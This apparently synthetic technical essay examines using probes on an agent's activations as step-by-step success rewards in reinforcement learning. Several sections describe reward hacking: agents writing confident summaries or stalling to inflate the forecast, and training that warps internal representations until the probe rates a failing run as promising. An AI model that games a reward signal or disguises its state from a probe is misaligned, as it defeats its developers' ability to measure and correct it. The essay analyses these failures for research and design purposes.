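# Using a Model's Internal Success Forecasts as Step Rewards in Agent Training

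## Delayed rewards in long agent tasks and the proposal to use success forecasts

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly writing some text and a command, which software executes before returning the result to the model. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do what earned a high reward. In long tasks, the reward usually arrives only at the end and carries little information about the individual actions. Some researchers have therefore looked inside the model for a signal that could be used to reward each action. While an agent works, its internal computations hold some information about whether it will succeed. The proposal is to read out this forecast after every action and reward the agent when its predicted chance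 of success has risen.

### One reward for fifty steps

Software repair is a typical case. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the program, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. A complete attempt is a run, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in many papers. A step, or turn, is one cycle in which the model writes and acts, and the environment responds. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs by two openly available models on such tasks. The median run had 52 steps, and the median number of edits was two. The agents spent most of their steps reading files, reasoning and running tests.

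Suppose an agent works on a bug for 50 steps. At step 13 it misreads a configuration file and follows the wrong idea for a while. It finds the faulty function at step 27 and repairs it at step 30, but breaks something else at step 38. After step 50 it stops, the tests run, and one fails, so the outcome reward, a single score for the whole run, is 0. Training then makes all 50 steps less likely, including the discovery at step 27. If the agent had avoided the mistake at step 38, the reward would have been 1, and training would have reinforced every step, including the misreading at step 13. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment.

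A widely used training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), shows the difficulty in its formula. The model attempts the same task G times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that task. Each run's advantage is the difference between its own reward and the baseline:

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

If two of eight runs succeed, the baseline is 0.25, each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The update then weights every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in a run by that run's advantage. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this separates good runs from bad ones but does not distinguish among the decisions within a run. *ProCredit* (2026) identifies two further problems. If all eight runs fail,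 every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. An attempt that nearly worked also counts the same as one that never got started.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, says that uniform credit systematically attributes success and failure to the wrong steps. This is true of any single run, but over very many runs the errors tend to cancel, because helpful steps appear more often in runs that succeed. The practical problem is therefore the number of runs that training needs. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that with 100 steps and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times worse than in a task the model answers in one go. This estimate comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, so the exact factor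 deserves little weight, but it seems clear enough that the ratio is worse in long tasks. Long runs also take a lot of compute to repeat. In one coding set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens per run.

The tasks are also getting longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can manage by its time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of the agent's own hours or steps. Agents are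 typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its measurements in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a task would take an expert many hours, a single verdict at the end gives little information about which of the agent's steps helped or hurt.

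A direct way to measure how much a step changed the chance of success is to restore the situation before the step, let the agent finish the task several times, do the same from the situation after the step, and compare the two success rates. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* does this for one selected segment of a run. Running eight continuations from each of 50 steps would take 400 additional partial runs to explain a single run. *ProCredit* avoids the continuations by running the task's acceptance checks after every step and rewarding the change in progress, which works where such checks exist and give partial results. Developers can also train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score intermediate steps. All of these methods supply step rewards, which are scores for single steps that come before the final result or in addition to it. A success forecast read from the agent itself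 could also supply step rewards, and in theory it would take the least computation.

### How researchers read a forecast from a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. Each layer of the network uses the list to compute new values and adds them to it. The list has 2,048 entries in both models that Silva and colleagues studied. It mixes information about the task, the conversation so far and what the model is about to write, and people can't read it directly.

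A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to extract one quantity from this mixture. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If such a simple formula works on runs that were not used to fit it, the activations must already contain the information in an accessible form, though this does not show that the model uses it.

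To build a success probe, researchers label completed runs with their final results, store the activations at each step, and fit a classifier to predict the label from them. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They took data with ten runs at each of 500 coding tasks, cut the runs after step 1, 3, 5 or 10, and passed the original text through the model again. They stored activations from several layers at the last token the agent had written, and fitted a logistic probe to them. Two of their precautions matter for any such study. They cut at fixed step numbers because a run's halfway point isn't known until the run ends. They also used all runs of a given task for either fitting or testing, never both, because otherwise the probe's predictions could rest on how often the agent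 solved that same task in the fitting data.

The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example of how a high AUROC can be misleading. An agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. The predictor ranks the failed run higher in 81 pairs and lower in one, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90 overall, but only 0.5 among runs of the same task, because they all get the same score.

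A forecast that only recognises hard tasks would make a good baseline, because a baseline is the expected result on a task, but it would be useless as a step reward. The task stays the same throughout a run, so its difficulty cannot explain why step 27 was better than step 13, and GRPO already accounts for difficulty by subtracting the group's average. A step reward needs a forecast that changes at the right moments within a run.

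### The proposal and its variants

Researchers have combined internal signals with training in several ways, and papers that sound alike often differ on one of four design choices.

| Design choice | Options | Core version |
|---|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Final success of the run; correctness of the current step | Final success |
| Source of the score | Activations; attention; output probabilities | Activations |
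| Copy of the model that supplies it | The copy in training; a frozen copy | Either |
| Role in training | Reward; baseline; selection of runs | Reward |

In the core version, a probe reads the agent's activations after every step t and returns a forecast p_t of final success. The step then earns the change:

r_t = p_t − p_(t−1)

If finding the faulty function at step 27 raises the forecast from 0.35 to 0.60, that step receives a reward of +0.25. A mistake that lowers the forecast from 0.70 to 0.40 receives −0.30. The agent still receives the outcome reward at the end. Crediting a step with the change in predicted return is an older idea, which Zhang traces to RUDDER, a 2019 method that trains a separate sequence model to predict the return from partial runs. Under certain conditions, rewards of this form count as potential-based shaping and leave the best policy unchanged. Rewarding the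 level p_t itself at every step would create a different incentive, because an agent could then collect reward by staying wherever the forecast is high.

Final success and step correctness are different targets, though easy to confuse. A step can be correct in a run that is already bound to fail, and a mistaken step may do no harm if the agent notices it two steps later. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from step correctness. Each of its test cases is a single step, labelled right or wrong, with the history that precedes it. The probes of Silva and colleagues predict a third target, whether the code in its present state passes its tests, and reach an AUROC of up to 0.83. Final success is easier to label than step correctness because every training run already ends with an outcome reward, whereas a person or an automated system has to judge each step before a step-correctness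 probe can learn from it.

Besides activations, a model's internal signals include attention patterns and output probabilities. Attention patterns show which earlier parts of the text the model draws on as it writes, and Kim and colleagues combine them with hidden states. Output probabilities are the likelihoods the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some methods use them to reward a step for making the known correct answer more probable. Kim and colleagues object that this requires a known answer for every training run. Many coding tasks have no single correct answer.

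The score also depends on which copy of the model supplies the activations. Reading them from the copy being trained takes almost no extra compute, but that copy changes with every update, so a probe fitted to earlier activations may be inaccurate on later ones. This effect is called representation drift. The alternative is a frozen reader, an unchanging copy that processes the same text. Its activations keep their meaning, but using it requires a second pass through a large model.

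Finally, a forecast can be used in training without serving as a reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the baseline in a method called POISE. A properly constructed baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing the goal of training, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the baseline. Choi and colleagues also suggest using forecasts to pick pairs of responses for preference training, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite earlier work that used forecasts from hidden-state probes to stop unpromising runs early and save tokens.

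Little of this work comes close to the core version. Silva and colleagues and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues read activations during long coding runs but don't use what they find to train an agent. Choi and colleagues do train a model, with the same compute budget for every method, but on problems it answers in a single response. Kim and colleagues design their score as a reward for agents that take many steps, but it concerns the current step rather than the final result. In a revision of their May 2026 paper, Choi and colleagues propose the missing part as future work. They would read value from the states carried across an agent's turns and track how it changes from one turn to the next, but they still intend it as a baseline.

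### Cheap feedback, and what may happen once it is rewarded

The argument for the proposal depends on the forecasts needing little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds about two thousand multiplications per step, compared with billions for each token the model processes. Kim and colleagues describe this as "near-zero marginal cost", and Choi and colleagues call the computation needed to update their probe negligible. This is hard to dispute for the readout itself, but the method also requires labelled runs at the start and, with a frozen reader, the second pass. Kim and colleagues' comparison of reward types somewhat favours their own method because it lists every rival as dependent on correct answers and theirs as free of them. Their probe also needed labelled steps once, before training, and many process reward models need labels on the same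 terms. Even if they take little computation to produce, fifty step rewards help only if they are right often enough to reduce the number of runs, environment steps or hours of computation that training takes to reach a given level.

The argument against this proposal is that a forecast may become inaccurate once it is rewarded. This can happen in two ways. First, the agent may learn behaviour that raises the forecast without improving its work. If the forecast rises whenever the agent writes a confident summary or reruns a test that already passed, training will make the agent do both more often, without necessarily raising its success rate. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Second, training adjusts the same weights that produce the activations, so it could change how the model represents a failing run until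 the probe scores that run as promising, with no visible change in what the agent does. Researchers call the result obfuscated representations. A frozen reader prevents the second problem but not the first, because the trained model can still influence the score through the text it writes.

A probe may also favor the wrong steps before any agent is trained on it. Kim and colleagues built test cases in which the history already contained an error, and the next step either continued the error fluently or corrected it. Their hidden-state probes ranked these steps at chance or worse, tending to prefer the continuation. Used as a reward, such a probe would penalize the agent for correcting its own mistakes. The result comes from adversarial cases and a single model with 7 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues had also fitted the probes only on histories without errors, which probably worsened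 the rankings. A success forecast fitted on real runs, in which agents make mistakes and sometimes recover, would at least have had the chance to learn that corrections make success more likely.

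## Theory: what a success forecast does to the learning signal

Similar-looking ways of using a success forecast in training have very different consequences. If each step is credited with all later changes in the forecast up to the end of the run, the forecast only makes learning less noisy, and a bad forecast does no lasting harm. Crediting each step only with the change in the forecast at that step can separate good steps from bad ones, but errors in the forecast then become errors in what the agent learns. Both results come from reinforcement learning theory that predates language model agents.

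### Value, advantage and the one-step difference

The state s_t is the full record of a run after t steps: the task, what the agent wrote and what the environment returned. The value function V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps acting as it does now. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(s) is the probability of success, and a success forecast p_t is an estimate of V(s_t). *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability by pooling runs instead of reading activations.

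The one-step difference compares the situation after a step with the situation before it:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at that step, which is zero until the run ends. In a three-step run, for example, the forecast might be 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after step 1 and 0.3 after step 2, with step 3 ending the run in failure. No reward can follow the end of the run, so the value there is 0. The differences are +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3, and they sum to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the first forecast (0.5). If step 3 had succeeded, its difference would have been 1 + 0 − 0.3 = +0.7, and the sum would have been +0.5.

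When the values are exact, the differences average to zero over the agent's usual choices, because the probability of success now is the average of the probabilities it may have after the next step. A step has a positive expected difference only if it is better than what the agent typically does from that state. This expected difference is the step's advantage, which a training algorithm would ideally use as the step's weight. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that the one-step difference is an unbiased estimate of the advantage if V is exact, and a biased one otherwise. Unlike noise, bias does not average out as the agent collects more runs.

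Their method, generalised advantage estimation, adds later differences with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_(t+1) + λ²·δ_(t+2) + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. (The full formula also contains a discount for delayed rewards, set to 1 here.) At λ = 0, only the step's own difference counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the outcome minus the forecast before the step. In the example run, the choice matters most for step 1:

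| Step | Forecast before → after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.075 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 → 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.55 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 → end, failure | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

### The shaping theorem

Adding step rewards to a task normally changes the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

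Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of step reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add to each step

F = γ·Φ(next) − Φ(now)

where γ is the discount the agent already applies to future rewards. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and vice versa. If there is no discount (γ = 1), two further conditions apply: every run must eventually end, and the potential of the end state must be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other form of step reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task, so it is safe only if the developer knows more about the task.

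To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Over the rest of the run, each potential is added once and subtracted once, except the first, which is only subtracted. With shaping, the expected total is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen points out that this identity holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

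The theorem holds even if Φ is a poor forecast, such as one from a probe that always outputs 0.5 or random values. The quality of Φ affects only how fast an agent learns. If Φ equals the value under the best policy, that policy's remaining value is zero in every state, which Klassen notes would make learning easy. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that store an estimate of Q for each state and action, shaping with a fixed potential produces the same updates as using those potentials as the initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that the agent corrects with experience.

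A success probe may not stay fixed, because developers can refit it during training and the activations it reads may change. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns, provided that each potential keeps the value it had when the agent visited the state. The shaped total is then still the original total minus the first potential, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated with random potentials that never converged. Developers can easily meet this condition for a success forecast by scoring a whole run with one version of the probe. The condition fails if one version gives a forecast of 0.7 after step 1 and a later version gives 0.6 for the same state at the start of step 2. The two numbers then don't cancel, which leaves 0.1 of extra reward in the run's total.

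### Rewarding the level of the forecast

A simpler design would reward the agent with the forecast itself after every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, makes the same distinction between a direct form, which rewards the current level of Φ, and a potential-based form, which rewards improvement in Φ.

If the reward at each step is the forecast itself, a failed run of ten steps with a constant forecast of 0.8 earns 8. A successful run with forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 earns only 3.1, made up of 2.1 from the forecasts and 1 for the outcome. The agent would learn to keep its forecast high for as long as possible and put off finishing. Rewarding changes in the forecast instead gives the successful run the higher total, because each run then earns its outcome minus its starting forecast. The successful run earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the failed run earns 0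 − 0.8 = −0.8 if its forecast was already 0.8 at the start.

If the level reward has a smaller weight, a failure must last longer to earn more than a success, but it still can. At a weight of 0.1, the ten-step failure earns 0.8 and the success 1.21, but a failure that lasts 50 steps earns 4. This can happen even when the forecast is accurate, because an agent with a real 80% chance of success can still collect more by waiting than by trying to finish the task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards that come from language models. It recommends the potential form unless a developer can justify something more general, because bad scores in any other form can change which policy is best.

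### With full returns, shaping is a baseline

Policy gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, adjust the model's weights in the direction

average of A_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s)

where π(a_t | s) is the probability the model gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. In the simplest version, A_t is the full return, meaning the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the run.

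If a developer adds the changes in the forecast as step rewards and sums the rewards from step t to the end of the run, the total is the outcome minus the forecast before step t, as in the λ = 1 column of the table. The forecast therefore acts as a baseline. Schulman and colleagues make the general point that, with full returns, shaping with Φ is algebraically the same as subtracting Φ as a baseline.

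Such a baseline cannot mislead the agent on average. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) sets out the reason in one line. For a baseline b(s) that doesn't depend on the action,

Σ_a π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = 0

Suppose a state has a true value of 0.3 and the probe estimates it at 0.7. The advantage of every action taken there is then 0.4 too low on average. Because the action probabilities always sum to 1, the effects of this shared error cancel over many runs. The error still adds noise, so the agent needs more runs to average it out.

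A good baseline has limited benefit for a similar reason. Suppose the agent is in a state with a value of 0.5, where half of its actions lead to a state worth 0.7 and the other half to one worth 0.3. The variance of the outcome is 0.25. The choice of action accounts for 0.04 of this, and what happens afterwards accounts for the other 0.21. Even with an exact baseline, the better action has an advantage of +0.5 in 70% of runs and −0.5 in 30%. The agent would have to take that action from that state about 21 times before its average advantage of +0.2 was two standard errors above zero.

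Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same division of noise on simulated robots. On the humanoid walking task with full returns, the rest of the run contributed much more noise than a better baseline could still have removed. They also found that learned value estimates left far more noise than exact ones would have. These are control tasks with small networks, so the proportions may not carry over to coding agents, but a baseline can't remove the later noise in either setting. I expect that noise to matter at least as much in long runs, where dozens of decisions follow each step.

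### Local credit and its price

Noise from later events disappears only if the algorithm stops counting those events. At λ = 0, step 1 of the example run receives +0.2 even though the run failed, because its credit depends only on the forecasts just before and after it. In the state worth 0.5, an exact forecast would identify the better action after one run instead of about 21. This is the local credit the proposal is meant to provide, and it requires trusting the forecast instead of the outcome.

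The state in the earlier example has a true value of 0.3 and a forecast of 0.7. A step that leads there from a state correctly valued at 0.5 makes success less likely, so its advantage should be −0.2, but at λ = 0 it is +0.2. The same forecast error was harmless when it applied to the state before a step, but here it trains the agent to take a harmful step more often. Collecting more runs only reinforces the mistake.

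Intermediate values of λ reduce the damage. If all the other forecasts are correct, the harmful step has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.4λ, which is zero at λ = 0.5 and −0.18 at λ = 0.95. A high λ therefore preserves the right sign but restores most of the noise from later steps. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as a more serious problem than noise because it can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data. They still recommend accepting some bias, and their simulated robots learned to run and stand up with biased estimates.

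A forecast error does no harm if it is the same for every state the agent could reach next. If a probe overrates all of these states by 0.4, the ranking of the agent's actions is still correct, and the extra 0.4 acts as a baseline. Local credit therefore depends on whether the probe ranks the possible next states correctly, and a probe that only recognises easy tasks cannot rank them.

The cut-off also determines whether training rewards the agent for misleading the probe. Suppose that at step 2 the agent writes a confident summary that raises the forecast to 0.9, when an honest report would have left it at 0.3, and the task later fails. With full returns, the agent gains nothing from the summary, because the reward at step 2 is 0.6 higher and the reward at the final failure is 0.6 lower. At λ = 0, step 2 is still credited with the extra 0.6, but the later reduction counts only against the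 last step. Training would then reinforce the summary and discourage whatever the agent did last.

### When the probe reads the forecast

The cancellation that makes a baseline safe requires that the baseline not depend on the action it is used to evaluate. Schulman and colleagues allow it to depend on any earlier state or action, but not on the current action. The activations at the end of a step already depend on the action the agent has just written, so a forecast made from them cannot serve as the baseline for that step.

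An accurate forecast is the most harmful here. In the state with value 0.5, suppose the probe reads the activations after the agent has written its action and correctly returns 0.7 for the better action and 0.3 for the worse one. The better action succeeds 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The worse action's is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Subtracting the forecast as a baseline therefore removes the difference between the actions that the agent needed to learn.

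Tucker and colleagues give a correction term that makes the update unbiased again. It equals the change in the baseline's average as the policy changes. They also examined the code for three published methods with action-dependent baselines and found that it departed from the unbiased formulas in the papers. These departures reduced noise but added bias, and they explained the reported gains. A biased update can thus work well in practice, but its success is then little evidence for the theory that was supposed to explain it. Choi and colleagues avoid the bias by taking each response's baseline from another response to the same prompt.

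In a run with many steps, the remedy is to use the forecast from before the step as the baseline and the forecast from after it as the next value, which the one-step difference does automatically. One can also read the activations before the environment returns a command's result, but the effect of that result then appears in the following step's difference, which adds noise.

### Where implementations depart from the theorem

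A developer can easily get the last step wrong by adding p_t − p_(t−1) after each step and the outcome reward at the end, without subtracting the last forecast. The total is then the outcome plus the last forecast minus the first, which rewards the agent for looking successful when it stops. Before the first forecast is subtracted, a strategy that succeeds 40% of the time and ends with an average forecast of 0.9 earns 1.3 on average, more than the 0.7 earned by one that succeeds 50% of the time and ends at 0.2.

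*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) analyses this error. In its example, an agent can choose between a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a goal with no reward and a potential of 1,000. For most discount factors, shaping makes the goal with no reward more attractive. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step doesn't help, because the potential of the state before that step then remains in the total. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a step limit.

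Discounting causes a subtler problem. In a failed 50-step run where the forecast stays at 0.8 until the end, the only non-zero difference is −0.8 at the last step. If the algorithm discounts future rewards by 5% per step, that penalty is only about −0.06 when discounted to the first step, so the agent can nearly escape it by stalling. The theorem's formula, γ·p_t − p_(t−1), prevents this by subtracting 0.04 for every step spent at 0.8, which brings the discounted total back to −0.8.

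Clipping the differences, which developers may do to keep rewards within a range, also stops them from cancelling. If negative differences count as zero, an agent that repeatedly breaks and repairs the same function receives a reward for each repair. A symmetrical limit has the same weakness. With a limit of 0.3, a sudden fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a reward of −0.3, while climbing back in four steps of 0.2 gives a total of 0.8. Clipping the forecast itself is harmless, because the clipped forecast is still a function of the state. Many algorithms also limit how far one update can change an action's probability. Whether an action reaches that limit depends partly on the sign of its advantage, so the results for baselines are only approximate for these algorithms.

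Normalisation within a group matters most for GRPO, which usually subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that when GRPO normalises the rewards of single turns this way, the update points in the right direction for large groups, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of runs in the group. The proof assumes that every run has the same number of turns, which is rarely true of agents.

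Two failed runs show why the assumption matters. Both start at a forecast of 0.5, so the differences in each sum to −0.5, but one run takes three steps and the other nine. The average over all twelve steps is −1/12. Subtracting it from every step raises the short run's total to −0.25 and the long run's to +0.25, so the agent would learn to take more steps before failing. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai et al., 2026) normalises step rewards within the group, discounts their sum and keeps the last potential, so the theorem does not cover its method, though the method may still work.

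The division can do more harm than the subtraction. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, a fixed rule scored the prediction, and the agent received a tenth of the change in its score as a reward. Every variant had the same budget of 150 updates with 32 runs each. Every training run that kept both this reward and the usual division collapsed, with agents that predicted perfectly but used all 50 steps without solving any tasks.

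Wang traces the collapse to groups in which every run fails and so gets the same outcome reward. Mainly the small step rewards vary in these groups, and dividing by their standard deviation scales them up to full size. Reducing their weight tenfold made no difference, because the division cancels the weight. The implementation also normalised each step's own reward instead of the sum to the end of the run, so the cancellation between steps never took effect. Without the division, the reward was harmless but didn't help. The 4-billion-parameter agent solved 51.6% of its tasks, against 52.6% for the same training with no prediction reward.

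Like the proposal, this experiment used long agent tasks and difference rewards, but its score measured how well the agent predicted its next observation, not the agent's chance of success, and did not come from activations. An agent can make its surroundings predictable by doing nothing, but doing nothing should lower a reasonable success forecast, so the same collapse is not certain. The stretching would still occur, so on a task the agent never solves, meaningless movements of 0.01 in the forecast could receive as much weight as real changes of 0.2 on another task.

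### Accuracy on the states that training reaches

We can work out from theory what a forecast error will do, but not how large the errors are. High accuracy on stored runs doesn't tell us how large they will be during training, because training changes the agent and therefore the success rate the probe has to predict. Suppose the original agent succeeds from a certain state 30% of the time and the trained agent 70%. A probe fitted to the original agent's runs still returns 0.3, so a step to this state from a state worth 0.5 gets less credit than it deserves. A frozen reader would not help, because the agent has improved.

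Training also changes which states the agent visits. With local credit, the agent moves towards states with high forecasts, including those that the probe overrates. An error that is rare in the runs used to fit the probe can become common once the agent has learned to produce it. Refitting the probe on new runs can correct such errors if the new outcomes arrive before the agent shifts to different states again. How quickly they must arrive depends on the probe, the agent and the task, and can only be measured during training.

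## Prediction studies: whether activations forecast the outcome of a run

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a success forecast on finished runs before training an agent on it. Published results range from near-perfect to barely better than guessing, and much of the spread seems to depend on whether the test compares runs of different tasks or of the same task. Early in a run, probes can often identify tasks that the agent will probably fail. There is much less evidence that they can identify which attempts at a given task will fail, which is the minimum required of a forecast used as a step reward.

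### Forecasts made before the run begins

The earliest possible forecast uses the model's activations after it has read the task and before it has written anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to these activations in models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems that the models answer in a single response. The probes used the activations at one of the last few prompt tokens. The label was whether the model solved the problem, for example with its single most likely answer or by majority vote over five answers. As controls, the researchers fitted one classifier to the words of each problem and another to its length. They tested the probes and controls on separate problems.

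For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for predictions from the words and 0.61 for predictions from the length. On code, the probe's advantage over the words was smaller for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (0.91 against 0.86), and the words did slightly better than the probe for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (0.83 against 0.81).

A forecast made before the run starts is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can serve as a baseline but not as a step reward. It can also help to choose a model for each problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues used forecasts this way to match their best model's accuracy on one maths benchmark at about 70% lower cost. Forecasts made during the run help with credit assignment only if they add information to the first one.

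### High scores in text simulations

The highest scores come from small models in simulated environments. *Goal-Drift Probes* studied a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989, far above predictors that used only behaviour, random projections or shuffled labels. The probes scored 0.99 on task types absent from their training data, and 0.97 to 0.98 when the experiment was repeated with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

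The step number might explain why the forecasts are accurate. An ALFWorld run ends when the agent completes the task or reaches the step limit, so an agent that is still searching late in a run will probably fail. *Goal-Drift Probes* removed all information about the step number that a linear formula could extract, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above at every layer. The forecasts therefore don't rely only on linear information about the step number, but they could still use non-linear information, such as whether the run has passed step 25. On two newly collected sets of runs, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91. This range is probably a better guide to performance on the new runs that training would produce.

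None of these controls compares attempts at the same task. The result on new task types is evidence that the probe has not merely memorised which types are hard, but tasks of one type also differ in difficulty, so the probe could still be detecting how hard each task is. The activations contain information about the task, since other probes in the same study identified it with 83.4% balanced accuracy.

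In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast outcomes from the first step onwards, as a step reward would require. They fitted a separate logistic probe for each of the first six steps, reading the last token of the agent's action, and kept all attempts at a task on the same side of the data split. Their main experiments used three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment. After one step, the AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft was 0.86. On ALFWorld, the same model's probe reached 0.815 over 477 runs. This is well below the other ALFWorld figure, 0.989, but the two are not directly comparable because 0.989 was measured a fixed distance before the failure and 0.815 early in the run.

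Ruan and colleagues found activations more useful than the behavioural features they tested, such as token probabilities, response length and the number of error messages. They used the forecasts to stop failing runs early while aiming to keep 95% of the successful ones. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, stopping early saved 41.6% of generated tokens with the activation probe and 9.9% with the behavioural features.

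That model's AUROC on WebShop also rose from 0.591 after the first step to 0.896 after the third. The task description did not change, so the probe must have used something else. It may have used the quality of the agent's choices, but the shop's replies can also reveal that a task is hard, for instance when no product matches. Runs that end early also drop out of the comparison. The pooled scores can't separate these explanations because they compare runs across different tasks. On TextCraft, with 100 tasks and eight attempts at each, at most 1% of the pairs of failed and successful runs came from the same task.

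Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, used the labels that come closest to what a step reward needs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on expert demonstrations for ALFWorld and for ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. From each step, they let the agent finish the task several times and averaged the final rewards, which estimates the value V(s) directly. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with reference cases, to label steps as successful or failing with an error rate of at most 10%. They labeled a step only if its average resembled those of just one of the two groups, successful or failing. They used 60% of the training runs for fine-tuning, 20% for calibrating the labels and 20% for fitting the probes. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and step number.

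For steps 2 to 10, the probes' accuracy was 83% to 100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50% to 100% on new ones and 60% to 95% on ALFWorld. These figures seem to be based on very few cases. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 labelled cases per step. With that many cases, a measured accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The ScienceWorld tables also appear to list F1 scores (a second measure of accuracy) under the wrong test sets, because some show 100% accuracy with an F1 score below 1, which is impossible for a single test set.

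The test is also easier than assigning step rewards because it leaves out the ambiguous steps, where a good or bad decision often matters most. Accuracy was highest at step 2, when the agent had barely acted, so the probes may have been detecting task difficulty.

### How task difficulty produces a high AUROC

When a study includes several attempts at each task, its AUROC is a weighted average of two different scores:

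AUROC (all pairs) = w · AUROC (same task) + (1 − w) · AUROC (different tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which both runs attempt the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was about 0.07% in coding runs of the model Laguna-XS.2, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. At that value, a probe that went from guessing to perfectly ranking attempts at the same task would raise the overall AUROC by only about 0.0003. If a study has one run per task, w is zero and the overall AUROC includes no same-task comparisons.

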